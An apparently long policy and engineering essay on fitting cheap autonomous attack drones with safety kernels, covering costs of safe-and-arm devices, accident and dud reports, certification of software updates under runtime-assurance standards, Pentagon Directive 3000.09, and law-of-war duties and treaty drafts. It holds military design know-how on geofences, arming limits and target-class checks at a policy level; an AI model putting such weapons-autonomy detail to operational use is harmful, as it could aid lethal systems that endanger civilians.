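Copying software costs almost nothing, but adding a $50 part to 8 million drones a year costs $400 million. Large orders may lower the part's price, though Zarubin doubts that this works reliably in wartime. BlueBird has increased its output for two years but is still short of time and money.

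The US Army is also trying to share hardware designs. Its Common Lethality Integration Kit standard specifies the mechanical and electrical connections between drone and warhead, as well as the safety-critical architecture, according to the Army's *Lethal unmanned aerial systems*. In *Drone Dominance 'R' Us*, Barth (2026) describes a safe-and-arm device built to the standard that identifies the attached warhead and adjusts its safety settings. The Army uses this device as the model for the standard, which is open to other companies.

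The Drone Dominance Program requires live payloads to pass a weapons safety review or have an approved waiver before its final trial. It offers selected munition makers help with that review and encourages payloads that fit several companies' drones. The program plans to buy more than 200,000 drones by January 2028, according to Senate testimony by West (2026). If they all used one approved device, a $1 million review would cost $5 a drone.

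### Weight, power and waiting for parts

A small safety board adds little weight and uses little power. If the board, receiver and cables weigh 50 grams, they take up about 3 percent of a 1.5 kg payload. If they draw 1 watt on a drone that needs 400 watts to fly, they shorten a 20-minute flight by about three seconds.

Getting the parts is harder. Zarubin says that components can take up to six months to arrive and that makers borrow at 2 to 7 percent a month. At those rates, six months of compound interest raises the cost of a $50 part to between $56 and $75.

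American makers face shortages as well. By August 2026, more than five months after the first Drone Dominance competition, they had delivered only 13,440 of 22,320 drones, and only three of the 11 companies had finished. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, suspects a shortage of parts that comply with the American ban on Chinese components, including the chips and navigation systems that a safety board also needs.

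A delayed part can cost a drone maker far more than the part's price. Under the program's second-phase terms, payment falls by 20 percent for anything delivered between five and eight months after the order. The reduction is $900 on a $4,500 drone and $650 on its munition, so a maker that delivers both late while waiting for a $37 receiver could lose $1,550 on each pair.

Speed also matters to the army. An official quoted in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II* said that battlefield requirements change every 45 days and that the program was happy with a "60 percent solution" it could improve later. A six-month certification would span four of those cycles. If the kernel stayed fixed, certification would delay the first drone but not later versions of the guidance software.

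### Accidents, duds and wasted drones

Deaths and injuries from unsafe munitions are well documented in individual cases, but nobody has published a rate. In May 2026, the munition on an interceptor drone exploded at its launch site in western Ukraine, killing two soldiers and injuring a third, according to Ukrinform's *Explosion of interceptor drone munition in Khmelnytskyi region kills two soldiers*. Investigators had not yet established the cause.

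That September, two Israeli reservists died in Gaza when their own crashed drone exploded. They had switched off its remote control and were moving it away from other troops, according to Israel National News' *They tried to move it to safety* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *IDF drone involved in recent fatal accident has history of failures* reports that drones of the same type had failed to detonate at least seven times before, and that three had exploded in 2025 while soldiers examined them. Switching off the remote control evidently did not make the warhead safe. A fuze that returned to a safe state when the signal stopped might have saved the two men, depending on what set off the explosive.

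Ukrainian drone maker Vyriy's "Popcorn" board has four stages of protection against accidental firing, including a pin that physically breaks the detonator circuit. dev.ua's *Miltech manufacturer Vyriy offered to "taste" its Popcorn* reports that the company already installs the board on every drone it makes and says it will not affect the overall price. This is good evidence that a basic safe-and-arm device is affordable, though Vyriy has not published accident rates with and without it. The board's self-destruct timer runs for 48 hours, which suits drones that land and wait for a target, but the warhead stays live during that time where civilians may find it.

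Duds are the largest measurable problem. If the 10 percent rate on Jajcay's team held everywhere, a million sorties would leave up to 100,000 unexploded warheads. His figures cover only one team in one sector, but a Ukrainian drone commander known as Madiar also told Kyiv Post in December 2024 that electronics sometimes fail to set off the warhead. He said some drones explode on the way, too.

In the village of Kozacha Lopan, residents took a fallen Russian FPV drone to a house and tried to dismantle its warhead. It exploded, killing two men and injuring two others, according to Ukrinform's *Two residents dead after drone explosion in Kozacha Lopan*. A device that disabled the firing circuit would have made the drone less dangerous to carry, but dismantling the warhead would still have been dangerous.

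No comparable count exists of small drones striking their own side's troops. Jajcay's team lost about 3 percent of its sorties to Ukrainian jamming that nobody had warned them about, and at least 3 percent to interference from other drones, but these losses wasted drones and were not attacks on friendly soldiers. Enemy jamming brought down 31 percent, and about a quarter of the team's drones had a fault that kept them on the ground. A geofence or a target list would not have prevented any of these losses.

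Without an accident rate, we can't calculate how much a safeguard saves, but we can use its price to work out how much it would have to save to be worth buying. Fitting a $23 device to 10,000 drones costs $230,000. Few armies would consider that money badly spent if it prevented one explosion that would have killed two soldiers.

### Whether expendable weapons can carry this assurance

The argument for putting the number of drones ahead of safeguards is a serious one. A drone that flies once, for a few minutes, cannot carry equipment built and tested to the standards of a rocket range. If safeguards leave an army under attack with 12 percent fewer drones, some of its soldiers may die because of the shortage. Commanders may also turn to other weapons, such as mortar shells, which cost less than $100 each, have no geofence and are usually less accurate than guided drones.

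The opposing argument is that a safeguard does the most good on the cheapest drones, because they are the most numerous and the same engineering work covers all of them. Suppose each drone flies once, a shared software fault leads to a wrong attack in one of every 10,000 flights, and a $1 million kernel would prevent half of those attacks. In a fleet of 2,000 drones, the kernel would prevent 0.1 wrong attacks on average, at $10 million per attack prevented. In a fleet of 500,000, it would prevent 25, at $40,000 each.

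This second argument is stronger for anything that makers can copy, such as a verified kernel, a fixed message format or a set of test images. It does not make expensive hardware affordable, but the hardware need not be aviation-quality if it usually fails with the warhead unarmed. A safety board that failed this way on 3 percent of flights would waste an average of about $15 per $500 drone, which an army could tolerate. Designers should spend most of their effort and testing on preventing failures that leave the warhead armed.

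### The limits a cheap drone can afford

The last column of the table shows how many fewer $500 drones a fixed budget would buy.

| Limit | Parts | Approximate retail cost | Fewer drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arming delay, disarm command and self-destruct | Safe-and-arm device | $23 | 4% |
| Search time, and distance from launch calculated from top speed | Separate processor with a clock | Up to $58 | Up to 10% |
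| Geofence with satellite signals | The same processor and a receiver | Up to $95 | Up to 16% |
| Target class, checked by a frozen recognition model | Second recognition computer | $250 or more | At least 33% |
| Precise geofence under jamming | High-grade motion sensors | More than the drone | More than 50% |

The first two limits are affordable on a very cheap drone, particularly if makers replace the $58 board with a simple timer circuit. The satellite geofence is harder to justify at this price because jamming often makes it useless near the front. The drones on Jajcay's team were built without a satellite receiver, compass or inertial navigation to save money, so they had no source of position for a second one to back up.

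On a $1,090 drone, the processor and receiver together would reduce the number of drones a fixed budget buys by at most 8 percent, which is easier to accept for a weapon that searches for its own targets. Neither this drone nor the cheaper one can have an independent check of target class or a boundary that stays precise under jamming. An army that wants those two protections on its cheapest drones would do better to keep a person choosing each target.

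## Certifying a fixed envelope while the software inside it changes

A one-time certification of a safety kernel saves money only if it stays valid after the next update. Under the proposal, reviewers would examine the kernel and its limits thoroughly once, and the maker could then change the mission software every few weeks without another review. Reviewers would not have to predict everything a new version might do, because the kernel would already prevent the worst behavior.

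### What the certificate would claim

Let $M$ be any version of the mission software, $K$ the kernel with its stored limits, and $\varphi$ a safety property, for example that the warhead never detonates outside the permitted area. The certificate claims that

$$\text{for every } M:\quad K \text{ unchanged} \;\wedge\; \text{inputs accurate} \;\wedge\; \text{conditions as assumed} \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi.$$

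The claim can cover every $M$ because the safe-set proof assumes nothing about how the mission software chooses its commands. Four premises have to hold:

1. The safety property depends only on the kernel.
2. The update does not alter the kernel or its stored limits.
3. The kernel's measurements stay as accurate as the certificate assumes.
4. The aircraft and its surroundings stay within the assumed conditions.

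The last two can also fail in flight without any update. Suppose the kernel itself fails on 0.1 percent of flights, jamming pushes its position error past the stated bound on 2 percent, and the wind or payload is out of range on 0.5 percent. The guarantee then lapses on at most 2.6 percent of flights. The drone may still stay within its limits on those flights, but nobody has shown that it will. Making the kernel ten times more reliable would lower the total only to 2.51 percent. Much of the certification effort should therefore go into the kernel's inputs, even though engineers know best how to verify its code.

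### Why full retesting can't keep up

The alternative is to test each new version of the whole weapon. By the $3/n$ rule, showing that a version fails less than once in 1,000 attacks takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the number required to about 4,740.

Requiring a test with no failures can also reject good software. A weapon that fails once in 10,000 attacks, a tenth of the allowed rate, still has about a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials. If it did, the maker would have to keep testing a sound version while troops at the front used an older one.

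A test range that manages 20 realistic flights a day completes 420 in three weeks. If none fail, that shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 140. More ranges would help, and the drones for 3,000 trials would cost $1.5 million at $500 each, even if none could fly again. The number of drone types is a bigger obstacle than money. Ukraine fields around 400, and testing each one 3,000 times every three weeks would take 1.2 million trials, or about 57,000 a day. Sharing guidance modules between types would reduce the number, though a module may perform differently with a different camera.

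Simulation is the best answer to this objection. A computer can run 3,000 simulated attacks overnight, and every new version should go through a similar test because it catches crashes, timing errors and obvious mistakes with little effort. But the resulting failure rate applies only to the simulated scenes, which will not include camouflage that an enemy adopts after the test.

Evidence about the kernel accumulates across software updates because the kernel stays the same. Testers can replace the mission software with a program that deliberately tries to leave the permitted area, arm too early or exceed the time limit, then count how often the kernel stops it. At 20 flights a day, they would reach 2,995 flights in about 150 days. The mission software would have been updated seven times by then, and the results would apply to every update. The test drones don't need live explosives, and most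 can fly again if the kernel works.

### Five updates

How much of the old certificate remains valid depends on what changes.

| Update | Premise in doubt | What happens to the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| New radio | Conditions, through power draw or interference | Stays valid after a short bench test |
| Heavier warhead | Conditions | Lapses until engineers measure the aircraft again |
| New navigation method | Accuracy of inputs | Stays valid only if the kernel has its own position source |
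| Retrained classifier | Dependence on the kernel alone | Stays valid for area and time, but not for target class |
| New target class | Unchanged limits | Lapses for target class |

The radio comes closest to the ideal case. A transmitter mounted a few centimetres from a satellite receiver can drown out the faint signals from orbit, but a bench test would reveal the interference. An update that removes the radio deserves much more attention. If the drone used to wait for an operator's approval and now attacks without it, it has become an autonomous weapon, even though its kernel and limits have not changed.

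If a heavier warhead raises a fixed-wing drone's total weight by 20 percent, the drone has to fly about 10 percent faster to stay in the air. At the same bank angle, a turning radius of 110 m then grows to 132 m, and a kernel still set to the old figure will start turning 22 m too late. The geofence controls where the warhead goes off, so if the bigger explosion makes fragments dangerous 20 m further out, the same boundary gives a nearby village 20 m less protection.

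If the kernel uses the output of a new navigation method, engineers have to establish the position error again. If the error stays within the stated bound on all of 59 test flights, they can be 95 percent confident that the bound holds on at least 95 percent of flights. To have the same confidence for 99 percent of flights, they need 299 test flights, all within the bound. At 20 flights a day, the tests would take three days or fifteen, and an army could fit either into a three-week cycle if the test terrain resembled the front.

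Retraining the classifier does not change the geofence or the timer, but it changes which objects the weapon classifies as targets on its list. The certificate should therefore cover each property separately. If it certifies the weapon only as a whole, officials will have to either withdraw the entire certificate after retraining or pretend that nothing has changed.

Adding "pickup truck" to the target list changes one of the limits, so the update cannot be approved on the grounds that the envelope is unchanged. Removing a target class is much easier to approve, because the weapon can then attack fewer kinds of target than reviewers have already accepted.

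### The rules for civil aircraft

Civil aviation already has a standard designed for this problem, ASTM International's F3269, first published in 2017 with a second edition in 2021. The standard describes how to put limits around an aircraft function that is too complex to certify in the ordinary way. The paper *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explained a working draft of the second edition. One stated goal was to let makers upgrade the uncertified function after the initial certification with as little change to the certification as possible.

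In the standard's terms, the mission software is the "complex function" and the fallback controller is the "recovery function". An input manager checks outside data before the monitor uses it. The monitor, switch and recovery function must all be developed and checked to the assurance level that the complex function's job would require, which is the highest level if a fault in that job could be catastrophic.

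The coverage rule is more useful for weapons. The designer lists the conditions in which the complex function is meant to operate, such as a range of speeds or sensor distances. Every point in that range must have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the designer has to build it or prohibit operation.

An autonomous drone would struggle to meet this rule. A geofence is covered where satellite signals are reliable, but after a long jammed flight the monitor may be unable to determine whether the drone is still inside it. The coverage rule would prohibit autonomous attack in that situation. It would be stricter about target class, because no verified monitor can reliably detect a wrong label anywhere. A maker could honestly certify the limits on area and time, but would need a person, or some weaker form of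 evidence, for the choice of target.

One worked example in the standard comes from the German Aerospace Center's ALAADy project. It studied a cargo drone that ends its flight if it breaches a geofence, so that it never flies over a populated area. The low risk to people below justifies lighter requirements for the rest of the aircraft. This reasoning is harder to apply to weapons because it depends on the ground below being unpopulated, which an army cannot assume.

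In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, NASA researchers Brat and Pai (2023) accept most of this approach but recommend keeping conventional development checks on the function inside the limits, even when a monitor is present, as a second layer of defence against unforeseen interactions. They note that F3269 supports using functions that have not gone through those checks. The standard also contains a warning against using runtime assurance to make up for poor design, which narrows the disagreement.

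A simple calculation supports NASA's position. If the kernel misses one attempted violation in 1,000, and a well-tested version of the mission software attempts a violation on 1 percent of flights, the drone breaks a limit once in 100,000 flights. If a careless update attempts a violation on every flight, the drone breaks a limit once in 1,000 flights, a hundred times as often, even though the kernel has not changed. Each new version therefore needs at least enough testing to show that it rarely needs the kernel to intervene.

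Brat and Pai also recommend checking that the conditions assumed during development match those in which the monitor operates, and that whatever disables the main system cannot disable the monitor too. Jamming can disable both on a drone whose autopilot and kernel depend on satellite signals. Brat and Pai call their recommendations preliminary and accept that machine learning raises assurance problems that a monitor does not solve.

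The broader idea has spread beyond aircraft. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a company's paper about its own product, finds a common pattern of independent checks around learned components in guidance documents for nuclear, aviation and space systems. It adds that these documents do not form one certification regime, so a maker cannot use a certificate from one field in another.

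### What Directive 3000.09 requires after a change

The main American policy is DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires testing to provide enough confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If the weapon can't do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing, so a drone with no radio link must end the engagement.

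This clause comes closer than any other in the directive to requiring hard limits, but it gives no number of minutes or kilometres and does not require a separate kernel. The same updated program that chooses the target could also check the time and location limits. A weapon built that way might comply when tested and lose its limits in the next update.

The directive addresses that risk by requiring testers to check that changes made after the initial operational tests have not degraded critical safety features, using automated tools and simulation where feasible. A separate kernel makes this much easier because testers can compare its hash with the approved one and run the limit-breaking program again. If the limits were spread through the mission software, testers would have to find every place where the update might have weakened them.

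Testers must also look for new "operating states". The directive defines these only as variables that reflect the system's status, but for a drone they might be transit, search, attack, fallback and ended. Each new or revised state needs its own tests, and a change to the table of permitted transitions between states may require repeating operational testing of the whole system. If an update adds a sixth state, "wait on the ground", the table grows from 25 entries to 36, and testers have to check, for example, whether a waiting drone can return to attack after its search time has run out.

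This works well for finding new modes of behaviour but does little to reveal new mistakes within existing ones. A retrained classifier may label ambulances as armoured carriers without adding a state. The drone still moves from search to attack when it classifies an object as a listed target, so the table does not change.

Most autonomous weapons that attack with lethal force also need senior approval, once before formal development and again before fielding. The exceptions include some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. In an urgent case, any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the requirement.

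A modified weapon needs both approvals again if any of these differs so substantially that the weapon falls outside what the officials approved:

- the system's algorithms
- the missions it is meant for
- the environments it is meant for
- the targets it is meant for
- the countermeasures expected from the enemy

The directive does not define "substantially", and two of the five criteria are hard to apply to frequent updates. Retraining changes a network's weights but not its structure, so a maker could argue that the algorithm is the same. A reviewer concerned with behaviour would disagree, and has the better case when the new version accepts objects that the old one refused.

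Wartime updates usually respond to enemy countermeasures, such as a new kind of camouflage, so a literal reading of the clause could send many of them back to the senior officials for review. But the clause applies only to modified weapons, so an army that kept its old software would avoid the review while its drones became worse at recognising targets. The directive partly makes up for this by requiring the armed services to watch for changes in the environment that call for more testing.

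How often a weapon needs new approval depends largely on how the first approval describes its scope. If officials approve one recognition model by name, the approval may be out of date in three weeks. They could instead approve any version that runs under a given kernel, against listed targets, in stated conditions and below a stated rate of false alarms. The directive does not rule this out, so the envelope argument could already be used to avoid many repeat approvals for American weapons, although the tests would still be required.

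An update can also turn a weapon that needs no senior approval into one that does. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, but under its glossary, an operator who selects a general class of target, or even a particular model of tank, has not selected a "specific target group". A drone that searches for any vehicle on a target-class whitelist is therefore autonomous under the directive, and an existing drone needs senior review if an update gives it this ability.

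Just Security describes a case that the glossary does not settle. An operator sends drones after a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for individual tanks in the same area, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the operator selected. An update that improves searching could make this far more common without changing the weapon's official category.

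The directive is a procedure for approving weapons. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, said in 2023 that it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system, Breaking Defense reported.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

These rules may be about to change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. The president issued the memorandum on 5 June, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), so the deadline was 3 September. The 2023 text remains the best public guide because news coverage shows no sign of a published update, though the Pentagon may have issued one without publicity.

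The memorandum directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment but also requires rigorous testing of AI systems. A clause directly relevant to updates requires agencies to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

A maker that can send new software straight to a drone has that ability. To comply, the Pentagon could require a government signature on each material update, or keep the mission-software key itself. Either would add a step to a process that takes a company like DevDroid only minutes. The memorandum does not define "materially", so someone would again have to decide which updates are material.

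### Faster software and lower-level decisions

The Pentagon's newest software rules favour speed. The Department of War (DoW), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, put its instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) into effect on 8 September 2026. The instruction covers software across the department, from office systems to code embedded in equipment. It tells teams to test continuously instead of only at the end, to automate checks on every code change, and to delegate decisions to "the lowest practical level".

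Under the Pentagon's rules for AI-assisted software development, a person must still review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, and independent government testers must periodically attack the software to look for weaknesses. Teams must also record which AI models, versions and important datasets they used to write or test software. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that developers also remain accountable for code an AI tool has written for them.

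A separate kernel makes the rule about safety-critical functions easier to apply. If all of those functions are in a small program that rarely changes, a person seldom has to review them. But if the recognition model helps enforce a limit on targets, it is arguably safety-critical too, and a person would have to review it every three weeks. The reviewer would learn little from reading the code, so the review would have to concentrate on test results.

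DoD's *SW Lethality Directive FAQs* (2025) confirm that weapon programmes can use the department's faster route for acquiring software. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) ask whether such routes can handle AI systems whose data and models keep changing. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a November memo is meant to shorten approvals for weapons that shoot down drones.

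Under the European Union's AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system that keeps learning after it enters use can describe future changes and include them in the original assessment. Those changes then do not count as a "substantial modification", which would need a new assessment. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, but an army could treat retraining in the same way by agreeing beforehand on the kind of data, the tests and the worst acceptable result.

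### Who decides that an update is small enough

The two American documents seem to conflict. Directive 3000.09 reserves decisions on substantial changes for some of the Pentagon's most senior officials, while the software instruction delegates decisions to lower levels. In practice the lower level probably decides first, because the senior officials review the weapons that the armed services submit, and the working group that advises on whether a weapon needs review does so only when a service or agency asks.

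The programme that wants to release an update can therefore also judge it too minor to report. The directive calls for a written record when officials place a weapon in one of the exempt categories, but not when someone decides that a modification is not substantial. Requiring a record of that decision too would take little effort, and investigators could then see who made the judgement and on what evidence.

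Much of the judgement could be automatic. Before each release, a computer could check four things:

1. The hash of the kernel and its fixed limits matches the approved one.
2. The kernel takes no data from any part that the update changes.
3. Weight, power draw and response times are within the approved ranges.
4. On a protected set of test images, the rate of false alarms on civilian vehicles is within the approved allowance.

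If all four pass, the maker could release the update with its own key or with a routine government signature. A failure on the second or third would send the update to a test authority for new measurements. A failure on the first or fourth would need a fuller review, and a new target class or kind of battlefield would go to the senior officials. If 400 types of drone each received 17 updates a year, officials would have 6,800 updates to classify. Even if nine in ten passed automatically, people would have to examine 680 a year, or about 13 a week, which is demanding but plausible for a dedicated office. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has ordered a single manager for unmanned systems, who could be given such an office.

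The choice of comparison matters more than the choice of official. Suppose a recognition model starts by mistaking 2 percent of civilian vehicles for tanks, and each update makes that rate 5 percent worse in relative terms. If reviewers compare each version with the one before and act only on a rise of 10 percent, they will never act. After 17 updates the rate is

$$2\% \times 1.05^{17} \approx 4.6\%,$$

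more than double the original, although no single step looked important.

Reviewers might not notice the individual steps. On 3,000 pictures of civilian vehicles, the first version would make about 60 mistakes and the second about 63. Chance could easily produce that difference, since the number of mistakes varies by about eight from one such set of pictures to another. Reviewers who compared the last version with the first would see about 138 mistakes against 60, a difference too large for chance to explain.

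Each version should therefore be measured against the one that the senior officials approved. Under the same 10 percent rule, the true rate would exceed the limit at the second update, though a test on 3,000 pictures would not show this clearly until several updates later. Small hardware changes need to be measured the same way, because ten successive 2 percent increases in weight compound to 22 percent, which widens a fixed-wing drone's turn by the same proportion.

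## What bounded behaviour leaves undone in the law of war

Approving a fixed envelope settles how the weapon may behave, but the law of war also places duties on the people who launch it. Three of those duties apply to every attack.

Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Proportionality requires attackers to refrain when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct advantage they anticipate. Precautions in attack require them to check the target, choose the means that endanger civilians least, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the attack would break either of the other two rules. The fullest statement of these duties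 is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which binds Russia and Ukraine but not the United States, Israel or Türkiye.

Hard limits cannot carry out these duties because they use too little information. Let $x$ be the place, time and target class of a possible attack, and $z$ everything else that matters, such as who is standing nearby and what the crew is doing. For many values of $x$ there are two situations, $z_1$ and $z_2$, with

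$$\text{lawful}(x, z_1) = \text{yes}, \qquad \text{lawful}(x, z_2) = \text{no}.$$

A rule that depends only on $x$ must either permit both attacks or forbid both. Limits on place, time and class can at most make situations like $z_2$ rare.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a drone without a radio link may search a 2 km square for ten minutes and attack only tanks and military radars.

In the first case, the drone finds a tank whose crew has climbed out with raised hands. The law protects soldiers who stop fighting and clearly show that they are surrendering. The tank may still be a lawful target, since the enemy could recover it, but the crew is standing beside it. The attack passes the checks on area, time and target class. A shorter search leaves less time for a crew to surrender between launch and strike, but that hardly helps if the crew surrenders because it has seen the drone coming.

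A person watching the camera feed could recognise a gesture of surrender, judge whether it was genuine and hold fire. Russian soldiers have surrendered to piloted Ukrainian drones. Recognition software might be trained to detect raised hands, but that would be another perception function that needs updating, and a missed surrender could kill several people.

The second case is a military radar beside a hospital. If anything, the target list makes this case worse, because it allows the drone to attack radars. A geofence can help if someone has mapped the hospital. In the earlier attack-fence example, a drone with a 200 m position error had to arm at least 550 m from the boundary. If fragments are dangerous out to 50 m, the drone would have to stay unarmed within 600 m of the hospital. That circle covers 1.13 km², or 28 percent of the square. With good satellite signals, the radius falls to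 405 m and the share to 13 percent. At either radius, the geofence would not protect an unmapped site, such as an aid station that opened in a school basement last week.

An exclusion circle around a hospital may also forbid a lawful attack on a nearby radar. If the radar is guiding missiles at a city, destroying it may justify some risk to the hospital, but the same risk would be excessive if the radar were a spare. A commander would have to weigh that risk against the military value of destroying the radar, and consider whether jamming it or using a smaller warhead would be enough.

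The third case is a civilian bus that enters the square after launch. A geofence keeps the drone in but does not keep anyone out. If civilian vehicles arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance that at least one arrives during a search of $T$ hours is

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda T}.$$

If an average of three vehicles arrive an hour, the chance that at least one arrives is 39 percent in ten minutes and 63 percent in twenty. In two and a half hours, about as long as a Harpy can search, an arrival is almost certain.

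The target list keeps the drone from choosing a bus as its target if the software labels the bus correctly. It does not protect the passengers if the bus pulls up next to a real tank as the drone begins its dive. A person would have to notice the bus and delay the attack until it leaves. A shorter search reduces both dangers, as does choosing an area without a road.

In the last case, the target has lost its military value. Suppose that eight minutes after launch, another drone has wrecked the tank, the attacker's own infantry has captured it, or a ceasefire has begun. The tank looks the same and is still inside the square. The time limit is the most useful of the three limits here. If such a change happens to a given tank once an hour on average, the formula gives a 15 percent chance of it happening within ten minutes and a 92 percent chance within two and a half hours. A commander who knows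 when a ceasefire starts can also set every timer to run out before then. But only someone with current information can know that a particular tank has lost its military value.

### How far a judgement at launch can reach

Some scholars argue that a commander can meet all three duties before launch if the bounds are tight enough. In 2013 the American legal scholars Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued that even a weapon unable to tell civilians from combatants could be lawful in some settings, such as an attack on tanks in a remote desert or on warships far from shipping lanes. They also suggested that commanders could set a ceiling on civilian harm in advance.

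Armies already rely on judgements made in advance. A gunner cannot recall a shell, so the decision to fire has to cover the whole flight. On this view, an autonomous drone differs only in degree, and an army can reduce the difference by having the drone search for less time and over a smaller area.

The difference in degree is considerable. A shell is in the air for a minute or so and falls on a place that somebody chose. A cruise missile may fly for more than an hour, but usually towards a chosen target. The drone in the examples has ten minutes and can choose among targets. The chance of a civilian vehicle arriving in those ten minutes stays below 5 percent only if vehicles enter the square no more than once every three and a quarter hours on average. An evacuated strip along a trench line might meet that condition, but an ordinary village road would not.

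A ceiling on civilian harm set in advance does not account for changes in the military advantage of destroying a target. It would permit the same harm whether a tank was about to overrun a battalion or was parked without fuel. Setting the ceiling at zero avoids the need to weigh harm against advantage, but the drone must then detect every civilian near the target, which requires the kind of software a safety kernel cannot verify.

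The duty to call off an attack is even harder to fulfil at launch. Defenders of the scholars' view can argue that the duty arises only when a problem "becomes apparent", so it never arises for a commander who has no link to the drone. Accepting this would reward armies for choosing weapons that leave them uninformed. The better reply is that the lack of a link already matters when the commander chooses the weapon. If a piloted drone is available and would work, the duty to choose the means least dangerous to civilians favours it.

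### What the ICRC would add

The ICRC argues that because the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target, the commander must assess in advance every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area of operation and for as long as it is active. It considers this possible only under strict constraints, so it wants a treaty that would limit the targets, duration, area and scale of an operation, confine these weapons to places without civilians, and require effective supervision and a way to switch the weapon off.

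It notes that armies mostly use autonomous weapons where civilians are absent or kept out, and that almost all of these weapons have a human supervisor who can intervene. A drone searching for targets beyond radio contact has no such supervisor, so protecting civilians would depend more on the other limits.

The ICRC also wants two outright bans. One covers unpredictable weapons, whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The ICRC's main example is a weapon that keeps learning after activation. A drone whose model is frozen before take-off does not do this, so it is less clear whether the ban would cover it. A maker could argue that the geofence and timer make the weapon's effects predictable even if nobody can explain why the network classified a van as a tank. That argument is adequate if the geofenced area contains only enemy armour. If it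 also contains farmers, the commander needs to know which objects the network is likely to confuse, and these limits do not provide that information.

The other ban covers weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to prohibit any autonomous weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents a person. The reasons include risks beyond the battlefield. Armed groups might acquire or modify such weapons, and police might adopt them even though human rights law permits lethal force only as a last resort.

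One objection to the ICRC's proposal is that infantry make up a large part of any enemy force, and an army under attack will not want to rule them out as targets. Another is that tanks have crews, so a ban that depends on the target profile would still leave a surrendering crew at risk. The proposal would still remove the targets whose legal status changes fastest. A wounded soldier and a fighting soldier may look alike to a camera, and the status of either can change within seconds if the fighting soldier surrenders or the wounded one resumes fighting. The ICRC finds it hard to picture realistic combat in which autonomous weapons that target people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law.

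### Whether existing law is enough

Russia and the United States both argue, in different ways, that the law already covers these weapons. According to an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026 (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*), Russia said it sees no convincing case for further restrictions or prohibitions. It added that autonomous weapons can significantly reduce harm, and that human control matters but each state should decide what form it takes.

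The United States objects to the term "human control". According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, American delegates argued in March 2025 and March 2026 that existing law does not require such a standard and that it could needlessly restrict legitimate military capabilities. They proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

These states have a point. Existing law already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and a weapon that recognises tanks better than a tired pilot does could save civilians. A treaty with fixed limits might forbid a longer search that would be safe in an empty desert.

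Existing law is limited as a safeguard because it sets no figures for how long or how widely an autonomous weapon may search. Each army would judge for itself whether its latest recognition model was good enough, and outsiders could rarely check. Austria warned the September meeting about a "myriad of national approaches". A required time limit or safety kernel is easier to inspect than a commander's good faith, although inspection would not show that any particular strike was lawful.

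Before the expert group adopted its text, Türkiye said that references to control and human judgement should not require constant direct control, United Nations records show. It also wanted to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had authorised beforehand. This position would suit many makers of bounded weapons. It means people exercise their judgement when they authorise the envelope, but it does not settle how narrow the envelope must be.

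### The Geneva draft of December 2025

States have come closest to agreeing on hard limits in the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which meets in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The draft, dated 18 December 2025, was provisional, and the group's members had agreed that no part of it was final until the whole text was.

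Its prohibitions mostly restate existing law. The most relevant one forbids using an autonomous weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. The practical measures follow, and states "should" take them:

- Limit the scale of an operation, including the types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements.
- Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time learning.
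- Make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it has a self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralization mechanism.
- Confine it to a defined perimeter and to "military objects".
- Review modifications that significantly affect how it identifies, selects and engages targets, or its expected effects.

Most of these correspond to limits that engineers could put in a safety kernel. But like Directive 3000.09, the draft sets no figures and does not require separate hardware.

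The limit on engagements applies to the whole operation. This matters for cheap single-use drones, because each can make only one attack but 1,000 of them can make 1,000. The drones would need radio links to keep a shared count, so when those links are jammed, the only dependable way to cap the total is to launch fewer drones.

The "and/or" in the third measure leaves a gap, because a drone with a remote off-switch and no self-destruct mechanism would satisfy it until jamming cut the link. The second measure restricts only changes the weapon makes to itself, not a new model that a technician installs the night before a mission. The clause on modifications covers that case, but it does not define "significant", just as Directive 3000.09 does not define "substantially".

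### What the 2026 texts changed

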